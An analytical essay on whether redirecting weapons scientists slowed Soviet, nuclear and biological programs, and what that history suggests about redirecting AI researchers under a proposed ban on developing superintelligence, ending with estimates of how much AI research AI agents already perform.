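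In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how long it took scientists to learn weapons work. The Soviet Union founded Vector, a virus institute near Novosibirsk, in the 1970s and staffed it with excellent civilian virologists. They took five years to learn weapons work, with experienced weapons scientists from another institute teaching them. American scientists, who started with no one to teach them, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough about their microbes to use them as weapons.

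Part of the reason is that microbes are less predictable than plutonium. They change, and they respond to conditions that nobody can fully measure. She describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning one step in growing a virus. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. Skill with one microbe is also little help with another, so a group that fails with anthrax and switches to plague more or less starts again.

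Secrecy slows learning further, because a hidden program divides its staff into compartments that cannot learn from each other. Moving work to a new site can also set a program back. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book, mentions long delays and repeated failures when the American and Soviet programs moved work between sites. Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble when it moved its laboratory from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

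Her account fits Aum Shinrikyo better than it fits the Soviet Union. Soviet managers were rigid, secretive and sometimes content with faked results, yet their program produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a defector. Enough money and time evidently made up for bad management. Some programs also stalled partly because their leaders gave them low priority, as was generally the case in the United States.

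The barrier may also be getting lower. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy. Eden and colleagues ask whether the same will happen with newer gene-editing tools. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, disagrees with her optimism that progress in biotechnology won't drastically weaken the barriers. Her claims about the past are better supported than that prediction.

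Her most uncomfortable conclusion was that at some Soviet institutes, Western grants had helped preserve the very expertise that worried the funders. At these institutes the important skills belonged to teams, rather than to individuals as they did elsewhere, so no member could have done the work alone. The grants often kept a team together in its old building, working on the microbes it had once prepared as weapons. She had thought that was sensible in the early 2000s, and reached her conclusion only after the interviews. Splitting up the teams would have let their expertise decay, but it would also have made it harder for funders to keep track of everyone. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel calls the ways in which such skills spread "poorly understood", and in 1994 the funders did not have the distinction between individual and team skills to guide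 them.

### When the people moved

After defeating Germany in 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union acted as if its specialists mattered a great deal. The United States brought in about 1,600 of them, including Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues, who launched captured V-2 rockets in New Mexico and went on to design American missiles. In October 1946 the Soviet Union rounded up more than 2,000 specialists, most of whom had no choice. Soviet engineers learned from the rocket specialists and flew a Soviet-built copy of the V-2 in 1948, and the government sent the Germans home in the early 1950s. Both countries had also taken rockets, parts and drawings, so it is impossible to say how much the people contributed by themselves. The Soviet case suggests that the specialists mattered most in the first few years, until Soviet engineers had learned what they knew.

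Gernot Zippe's career is a clearer example. An Austrian engineer held in the Soviet Union, he helped develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium. He left in 1956 without his papers and rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. One man carried the technology across a border, although he had a well-equipped laboratory to work in when he arrived.

More than twenty people in Britain's bomb project had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but Congress ended the collaboration in 1946 and their records stayed behind. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to copy the bomb used at Nagasaki without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the parts and explain the principle, but they had not worked in every division of the laboratory, and often they didn't know how to make a component even when they knew what it should be like. Early plans for the whole British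 atomic research center assumed fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology makes it possible to compare Britain with other countries:

| Country | Start of development and first test | Help from an earlier weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Documents from a spy, but no people |
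| Britain | 1947–1952 | More than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955–1960 | None known in weapon design |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Soviet training and a reactor, but no bomb design |

No later program was faster than the first, even though everyone working on the later ones knew that a bomb was possible. This is the table's strongest support for the idea that each country had to learn the skills again. But Britain, which had twenty veterans, took as long as France, which had none, and longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. The dates are a crude measure, because they include the time needed to produce uranium or plutonium, and Stalin gave his project higher priority than Britain gave its own. Even so, a few experienced people seem to have saved Britain less time than it had hoped. If that is typical, a handful of Soviet designers moving abroad would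 have done less harm than governments feared in 1992.

### When only documents and parts moved

European engineers later built on Zippe's centrifuge, and by the 1970s their designs were recorded in drawings that could be stolen. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about enrichment while working in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took the designs home. Pakistan's program benefited from what he had seen there as well as from what he had copied. The network he later ran sold drawings and components to countries whose engineers had never worked at Urenco.

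Libya was Khan's most ambitious customer. According to Dennis, Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and notes that Muammar Gaddafi often bought advanced weapons his own forces could not operate. When Libya gave up its program, it had crates of centrifuge parts but had not enriched any uranium.

Iran did better than Libya with similar goods. It bought centrifuge drawings from the network in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in reactors. Nineteen years is slow, though Iran had suspended the work for part of that time during negotiations. Iran had engineers who could learn by breaking machines, and Libya had very few, so the usefulness of the same shipment can depend heavily on who receives it.

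Two other cases also suggest that documents are not enough. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a detailed design for a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official compared the design to a cookbook, which "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq spent heavily on foreign machine tools, furnaces and software, and collected the published literature thoroughly. After the 1991 war, inspectors found at least five bomb designs, each better than the one before, but none finished. They blamed a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to take a harder route to fissile material.

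These cases support Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a program but probably does not stop it. A buyer with money, patience and its own engineers can make up for not having teachers.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory tried to find out how far a country could get toward a nuclear weapon without anyone to teach it. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a credible weapon using only unclassified publications, and a third joined a year later. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could communicate with the laboratory's overseers only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They submitted a design after about three person-years of work, and in April 1967 the laboratory told them the result of an imaginary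 test.

Officials called this Nth Country Experiment a success. Years later one of the participants, David Dobson, recalled Frank telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's. If so, it is hard to argue that designing a bomb requires tacit knowledge passed on by experienced designers, since none of the three had ever met a bomb designer at work.

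In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) finds no proof that the design was a failure and no evidence that it was a success. He guesses that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Censors removed most of the technical assessment from the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* by Frank, Dobson and colleagues (1967), but a few sentences of a critique by two reviewers survive. Livermore's own calculations, using programs that the three men did not have, differed from two of their figures, and the reviewers thought that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted".

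The experiment also left out most of the work that takes tacit knowledge. Dobson and colleagues state that the rules excluded the production of nuclear material, engineering and fabrication, which is where the Soviet and British programs had the most trouble. Livermore's staff did the supporting calculations for the three physicists. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment is good evidence that paper designs are no longer scarce, but it does not show how long an actual Nth country would have needed to turn a design into a weapon.

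### When somebody killed the experts

An enemy can try to slow a weapons program by killing the people it depends on. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranians linked to nuclear work, and in November 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons research. Most analysts attribute these killings to Israel. In 2013, Dennis described the targeting as a possible "ominous extension" of efforts to slow Iran's program.

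There is little visible sign that the killings delayed Iran's nuclear program. Five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. By then it had been running centrifuges for years, and many people knew how to operate them. The killings might have set back work on the bomb itself, which takes different skills, but outsiders could not tell.

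In June 2025 Israel attacked on a much larger scale. Joshua Zarka, its ambassador in Paris, told the Associated Press that the strikes had killed at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers, and that losing the whole group at once had set the program back by years. One of the dead, Fereydoon Abbasi, had survived a car bomb in 2010. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialized in nonproliferation, also expected a delay, but told the AP that the blueprints would survive and the next generation of PhD students could work from them.

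Zarka had an obvious reason to call the operation a success, and nobody can separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of bombing Iran's enrichment sites in the same days. But his reasoning fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews. If the important knowledge belongs to a team, killing most of its members does a lot of damage, while killing one does little. Fitzpatrick's doubt also fits the evidence, because Iran had had more than two decades to train successors and keep records. The killings are therefore weak evidence that people are indispensable. They suggest that experts are hardest to replace early in a program, before they have taught anyone.

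### Could one Klaus Fuchs be enough?

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in June 1945. He then worked on the British bomb, where colleagues found that he remembered the American work outstandingly well. If one man could help two countries build the same weapon, a redirection program that reached half of the senior scientists in Russia, or even nearly all, might have achieved nothing.

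*Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of secret reports in the security service's safes, most of them American. Even with this material, and Fuchs as an exceptional source, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American atomic bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, was questioned for requesting 70 people, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later said that his staff had to do "all the same calculations and experiments" themselves, and that engineering was the most troublesome part. An experienced mechanical engineer had to take charge of the engineering in 1948.

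Fuchs did save the Soviets some effort. Because they knew that a plutonium bomb had worked, they could safely concentrate on one material and one design, while the Americans had pursued several. A spy's information is most useful to a country that already has good physicists, factories and a government willing to pay, so Fuchs's information helped the Soviet Union far more than it would have helped Libya. A strong program may also lack only one thing, which is why a case like Danilenko's is worrying. Dennis believes that Iran brought him in to teach a single specialty, making fast detonators.

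The objection therefore shows that leaks can do harm even though building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge. It also shows a limit of redirection that more money would not have removed. Fuchs already had a good job in a famous laboratory and acted from communist conviction, so a grant for civilian research would not have changed his mind.

### What redirection relied on

Human know-how is slow to teach. Because apprenticeship took five or ten years, Iran or North Korea could not quickly staff a department by having one defector train others. Keeping most of the experts at home for a decade therefore caused a useful delay, even if they left later. The delay was shorter for countries that already had trained engineers.

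An expert can also be in only one place at a time. A funder could visit a designer in Sarov and confirm that he was not in Tehran, but it could never track a copied file that way. E-mail later weakened this advantage, though hands-on skill is hard to teach by e-mail. Even a year of lessons in person was not enough for the Belgian researcher.

Skill decays when people stop using it, so civilian work could reduce the danger over time instead of only postponing it. Few of the programs took full advantage of this because part-time grants left many scientists free to continue weapons work. Nobody knows how fast people forget these skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tried to measure the rate but found that it depended too much on the surroundings. She thinks veterans of Soviet weapons work who stopped thirty years ago would still relearn it faster than a beginner could learn it.

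Finally, a person who has the knowledge can accept an offer. In 1993 a foreign government could give a weapons scientist most of what he wanted at little cost, whereas governments had to guard uranium or buy it. The same scientist could also accept somebody else's offer or, like Fuchs, give the knowledge away for nothing.

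## What has been proposed for AI researchers, and would they accept it?

Proposals to halt the development of more powerful AI cover chips in great detail, but give much less attention to what the researchers would do instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, leaves open the question of how governments could keep experts away from dangerous AI work, and suggests the former Soviet scientists as a case to study. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction.

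In November 2025 the institute published the full text of a possible agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

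### What the draft would forbid

The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some openly available models had already exceeded by 2025. It would also require inspections of every sizable cluster of AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that these limits would fail without a ban on some research, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start.

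Article VIII therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train models outside monitored sites, making AI chips, and designing more efficient ones. An international body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which they would have to stop. Governments could not fund, host, supervise, publish or teach prohibited research. The ban on teaching matters because Soviet expertise could spread through foreign students, one of the less visible routes.

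The article permits and encourages AI research for particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modeling and medical diagnosis. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could continue to offer their existing models. Many displaced researchers could therefore find legal work close to what they did before, perhaps without changing employers, which Soviet bomb designers could not do.

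### Does the ISTC show how to keep track of researchers?

Article IX deals with enforcement. Each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted research, punish violations, and receive reports of restricted discoveries made by accident. International officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor their employment, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. An earlier paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), suggested tracking where key researchers were to make sure they had not joined a secret project.

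Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring employment, but the center only funded and audited projects. It did not track what scientists did on the days it hadn't paid for, which made up most of the year for most grant holders. It also could not see what happened at institutes that never applied, or follow applicants whom no government funded, such as the physicist who lectured in Iran.

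They also cite the center as evidence that incentives can complement penalties, since some experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". The record supports this claim better. Russian scientists with Western grants told interviewers they were less willing to work for rogue states, and Russia's exit law acted as a kind of penalty. But an AI program would have to get people to give up the restricted work entirely, while the ISTC never tried to end Russia's own weapons research, and many grant holders continued to do it.

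The draft's other precedent for paying researchers is Project Overcast, the secret program that brought German rocket engineers to the United States after World War II. Scher and colleagues describe it as a way of controlling researchers by paying them well to serve the state. The engineers kept building missiles, so Overcast shows that a government can hire experts but not that it can move them into different work.

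The payments appear only in the commentary. Articles VIII and IX create no employer, budget or pay scale for displaced researchers.

### How many people would this involve?

Restrictions on people are more practical if few people matter. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave that August, put the technical staff of the top AI companies at 1,000 or 2,000. The November draft raised the figure to about 5,000 and gave several wider and narrower counts:

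| Group, in Scher and colleagues | Number |
|---|---|
| People the head of an Amazon AI laboratory would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds |
| Named contributors to six leading models | 2,708 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
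| Professional software developers | 47 million |

These estimates vary even more than those for Soviet weapons scientists, again because each counts a different group. The Amazon executive's estimate resembles Robert Gallucci's estimate of 100 to 200 people able to direct a whole nuclear program. But it counts only the people one manager would trust with an expensive project, and others could probably do the work, though less efficiently.

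The figure of 5,000 is a rough guess. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese companies, then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies that publish no such lists. The figure is probably too low by now. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, that Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, five times as many as at the end of 2024. Not all of them are technical staff, but other companies have presumably grown too. In his 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

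All these counts assume that people, and not AI systems, still do most of the research.

### A catalog of inspections with no jobs in it

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check or improve compliance with a research ban. About ten act directly on people. Officials could interview researchers, give them polygraph tests, install monitoring software on their work computers, or run sting operations to catch anyone willing to join a secret project. They could also require some researchers to work in secure rooms without personal devices.

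The catalog's mildest measure is "researcher education and outreach", in which officials explain the rules, the penalties and how to report a violation. The catalog has no employment program and would not pay researchers to leave the field. Its only payments would go to whistleblowers, including researchers who report their colleagues. The model is an American securities program that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

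The omission is understandable in a paper about verification, because a job offer does not prove that anyone is obeying the rules. But Scher includes education, which he says is not verification either. A full-time civilian job would arguably provide better evidence than a lecture on the rules, since the employer would know what the researcher did most days. The ISTC lost much of this advantage by paying people for only part-time work.

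Monitoring researchers is useful partly because their experiments can be hard to detect. Scher cites a study by Barnett, who found that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models had needed fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. Testing an idea at full scale takes many more chips. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach".

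He expects the law itself to stop most of the research. He informally guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because researchers would fear prison, investors would withdraw, and the work would acquire a stigma. He calls the guess speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If 5,000 people do the research now, the remainder would equal the work of 50 to 500 people. The upper figure is more than three times the number the Amazon executive would trust to build a frontier model, though the people who defied a ban would not necessarily be the best ones.

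Redirection probably would not reach this remainder. Scher worries about secret government projects and ideologically motivated academics. A grant is unlikely to tempt someone who continues out of conviction, as Klaus Fuchs did. A government with a secret project could falsely declare that its researchers had moved to civilian work, and inspectors would need their own evidence to disprove it. The ISTC had a milder version of this problem, because it relied on host governments to certify who was a weapons scientist.

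### What would it cost to match their pay?

Soviet weapons scientists were cheap to support because they were poor. A full year's work on ISTC projects paid at most about $4,800, and total project costs in the early years came to about $8,300 per participant.

Leading AI researchers are rich. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that Anthropic's average employee cost the company $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. Of the $1.7 billion total for the quarter, $1.1 billion was stock, according to 杨's article. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Applied to 5,000 people, these averages give the following yearly costs:

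| Pay to match | Per person | For 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff costs, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million | $6.4 billion |
| OpenAI, stock only, 2025 | $1.5 million | $7.5 billion |
| Anthropic, all staff costs except stock | $0.45 million | $2.3 billion |

The averages cover all employees, including lawyers and salespeople, so they probably understate what technical staff earn at these two companies. But the 5,000 include people at Chinese companies and elsewhere, whose pay may be much lower. Matching Anthropic's average for 20,000 people, a number within Scher's more recent range, would cost about $26 billion a year.

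Even $6.4 billion is more than five times what Sharon Weiner estimates the United States spent on redirecting Soviet expertise through 2008, before adjusting for inflation. Per person, it is about 265 times the most a scientist could normally earn from the ISTC in a year. But governments prepared to halt the development of frontier AI could find the money. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026).

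The shares are a bigger difficulty than the salaries. Fore puts the combined wealth of Anthropic's employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each, and reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. If that total includes the seven founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million, which is still enough to live on without a salary.

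People with that much money are unlikely to take a government job for the pay or to sell their knowledge out of need. High pay also does not always keep people in a job. Kabir notes that a researcher whom Meta had reportedly hired for more than $1 billion left after a year.

### What would change if the work became illegal?

A ban would make redirecting researchers cheaper because no company could legally pay for the restricted research. A redirection program would compete only with the remaining legal jobs. It would also have less reason to match the stock awards, whose value depends largely on the expectation that the companies will build better models. Judging by Anthropic's staff costs, including benefits and payroll taxes but not stock, a generous upper limit for paying 5,000 people would be $2.3 billion a year.

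Most of those people would probably need no support, since they could keep working on existing products or move into permitted research. If one in five needed it, the cost would be about $450 million a year, close to the annual Nunn-Lugar budget of the early 1990s, not adjusted for inflation. One in five is only an illustration, and the true share would depend on how many jobs the companies cut.

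For people without large savings, a ban could recreate the financial need that made redirection possible in Russia. It could also leave experts open to foreign offers, as the ban on senior Baath Party members did in Iraq. The ISTC's first grants came too late for the worst of the hardship, but the parties to an AI agreement would have warning and could have contracts ready on the day a ban took effect.

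Many researchers would comply without being paid to. Scher and colleagues argue that most want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". The Soviet experience gives this some support, since most of the biological weapons scientists whom Iranians reportedly approached turned down far higher pay.

Even a ban would not end every competing offer. A country outside the agreement, or one cheating on it, might need only a few people and could offer each far more than a program designed for thousands. Governments could respond by restricting travel. In his talk, Scher pointed out that the United States already has procedures to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting, and suggested applying them to AI researchers. The draft mentions a precedent for welcoming scientists instead, a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise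 in weapons and other advanced technology.

American courts might also weaken the ban. Scher acknowledges that the constitutional right to free speech could protect some research and publication. The best-known cases, over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and the publication of encryption software, ended before the Supreme Court could rule on the question. If researchers could lawfully continue part of the work, the companies could keep paying them for it, and the cost of competing would rise again.

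Shareholders would have a strong reason to fight the agreement before it took effect. Anthropic's ordinary employees could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. If a ban came soon afterward, they would still hold more than half of their stock. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on financial markets, but they do not propose to compensate employees. Fully compensating Anthropic's employees alone could cost up to $232 billion, enough to match the pay of all 5,000 researchers for as long as 36 years. If researchers reject an offer made before any ban, the potential loss on their stock is a more likely reason than the salary.

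### Can researchers be persuaded to move without a ban?

AI researchers can already move from capability work, which makes models more powerful, to work on making them safe. The easiest way is to change teams within the same company, which doesn't necessarily mean giving up stock. Anthropic has an Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI had a similar team called Superalignment but disbanded it, so this option depends on the employer.

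Leaving for a government or nonprofit job costs more. Anthropic's stock expense averages about $830,000 per employee a year, and someone who quits would usually give up future stock awards. Employees who are already rich can most easily afford this. They include many early hires, who may also have some of the most valuable knowledge.

Many AI researchers are worried enough to consider such a move. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. But people who worry do not always quit. Elon Musk also warns about the danger, yet he has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him.

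An ordinary researcher can reason the same way, with some justification. A Soviet designer who refused to work for Iran withheld a skill that Iran could hardly find elsewhere. But when a researcher resigns from a leading AI company, hundreds of colleagues can continue the work, and the company can hire a replacement. A ban that applied to every company would remove this excuse, and that is a better reason to combine redirection with a ban than the saving on salaries.

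Scientists have sometimes agreed to limit their own research. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists adopted voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They ruled out some experiments as too dangerous, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. But the biologists could continue with safer experiments in the same field, while many AI researchers would have to give up the main aim of their work.

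An online proposal, *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, considers paying capability researchers $1 million each. Paying 5,000 of them would cost $5 billion, somewhat less than matching Anthropic's average cost for a year. The organizers would need competent staff, as the ISTC did, to define the problem, choose whom to pay, stay in touch with them and review their work. The proposal also warns that the plan might backfire by intensifying the race among AI developers and so increasing capabilities.

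Safety research can also advance capabilities directly. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also more useful and profitable. For example, researchers concerned about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This method helped turn language models into popular products. Paying a talented capability researcher to improve such methods could speed up the work that the program was supposed to slow down.

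The ISTC screened proposals for military uses and found biology the hardest field to judge, because defensive and offensive research look alike until a late stage. AI safety research would probably be hard to judge for the same reason. Under Article VIII, the international body would have to decide whether a new training method mainly made models safer or more capable, and often the method would do both. Work on drug discovery or climate models would carry less of this risk, although some researchers might find it a poor substitute.

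Some could also become inspectors. Most of the ISTC's inspectors were reportedly former weapons scientists, and Scher's catalog calls for officials who can tell whether a company's training code contains a new method. Few people outside the leading companies have the experience to do that. The work would use researchers' knowledge without extending it, and might appeal to those who share the worries behind the agreement. But it would keep their skills current, so if the agreement collapsed, they could quickly go back to building more powerful models.

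## How much would redirecting researchers achieve once AI does the research?

The computer programs at Arzamas-16 could not design bombs without the laboratory's designers, but a leading AI company that lost most of its researchers would still have its AI agents. These are models that work through long tasks by themselves, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes over 90 percent of the company's code. Scher expects that by the time any international agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, "perhaps all of it".

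The more of the research AI can do alone, the less the research would slow down if people left. Nobody has measured this directly, but AI companies have published several relevant figures.

### How much of the research does AI do now?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other internal documents and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared each type of work, and a separate Claude model graded the results on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.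 The scale runs from AI playing no part to AI working without people. "Led" is one step below the top and means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

The share of work credited to AI depends heavily on which step one counts from. Over 90 percent of the work reached at least the step called collaboration, but none reached full autonomy. Claude assigned the grades, so any tendency to overrate its own role would inflate the figure. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026), so an hour spent choosing the next model's design counts the same as an hour spent repairing a data pipeline.

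OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks researchers gave them, with nobody stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent by the November report. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

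Success rates on tasks delegated to AI agents exclude the tasks researchers kept for themselves. Researchers may also have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, which would raise the rate even if the agents had not improved.

An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), also counts hours. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher. But a day an agent spends on a dead end adds as much to this total as a day it spends finding a better training method. Agents also needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the six months to July.

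The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the speedup. But it had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

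### What do agents still do badly?

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Kelly Hong tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of model capabilities. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model could take over a departing researcher's job. Epoch's staff analyze the AI industry and do not train frontier models, so the result may not apply exactly to researchers who do.

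OpenAI's researchers complained about the research judgment of its AI agents and about "AI slop". When the company traced a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, staff credited them to people. But staff said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

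Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is still a much smaller task than choosing a good research program. OpenAI found in September that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, though that may be partly because researchers seldom asked them to plan.

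### A toy model of losing most of the researchers

A toy model can show how much these differences matter. Suppose a share *r* of an organization's researchers leave, and AI had been producing a share *a* of its research output. The model leaves out computing capacity for now and assumes all researchers are equally productive.

If AI and human labor are substitutes, an hour of one can replace an hour of the other, and output is the sum of the two. The people who leave reduce output by *r*(1 − *a*), to 1 − *r*(1 − *a*).

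If human and AI labor are complements, each is more useful when there is more of the other, as with architects and builders. A common model multiplies the two kinds of labor instead of adding them. If a share *r* of the people leave and the amount of AI labor stays the same, the fraction of output left is (1 − *r*)^*b*, where *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output depends on people. If *b* is 0.5, losing 1 percent of the people reduces output by about half a percent.

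| Case | Output left if 50% leave | If 80% leave | If 99% leave | Time to make a year's progress if 80% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing (*a* = 0) | 50% | 20% | 1% | 60 months |
| Substitutes, *a* = 0.26 | 63% | 41% | 27% | 29 months |
| Substitutes, *a* = 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 90% | 13 months |
| Complements, *b* = 0.5 | 71% | 45% | 10% | 27 months |
| Complements, *b* = 0.1 | 93% | 85% | 63% | 14 months |

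When 80 percent of the people leave, the result depends more on how much AI contributes than on which formula is right. For example, the substitutes formula with *a* = 0.26 and the complements formula with *b* = 0.5 give nearly the same answer. The formulas diverge when almost everyone leaves. Output never falls below the AI share under the substitutes formula, so the last departures matter little, but it falls toward zero under the complements formula. At *b* = 0.5, raising departures from 80 to 99 percent cuts output from 45 to 10 percent.

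If people and AI are complements, the last researchers to leave matter most. That is a problem for redirection, because they are also the ones a program is least likely to reach, such as people who carry on out of conviction.

### Which case is closer to the truth?

How much redirecting researchers would achieve depends on whether other people or AI can take over their tasks. METR researcher Kwa and a reader who replied to Kwa's post discuss the extreme case, in which other work strictly limits what faster coding can achieve. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI cannot speed up that work, even instant coding would at most double their output. In that case, losing 80 percent of the people who do the limiting work would cut output by 80 percent, however many hours the AI agents ran.

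But the researchers who remained could hand over everything AI agents do adequately and concentrate on choosing directions and judging results. If those tasks take up a fifth of the present staff's time, the remaining fifth of the staff could in principle do all of them. They would have to be good at those tasks, though, and a skilled infrastructure engineer may be no better than Claude at choosing a research direction. The effect of redirecting researchers could therefore depend as much on which ones leave as on how many.

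Anthropic's 26 percent figure measures work that Claude led, which is different from a share of labor, so it should not go into the first formula without a warning. It may be too high, because people supervised all of that work and some of it would have failed without them. It may also be too low, because Claude contributed to most of the work that it did not lead. Depending on the step chosen, the same survey of tasks could put *a* at 0, 0.26 or 0.9, almost the whole range in the table.

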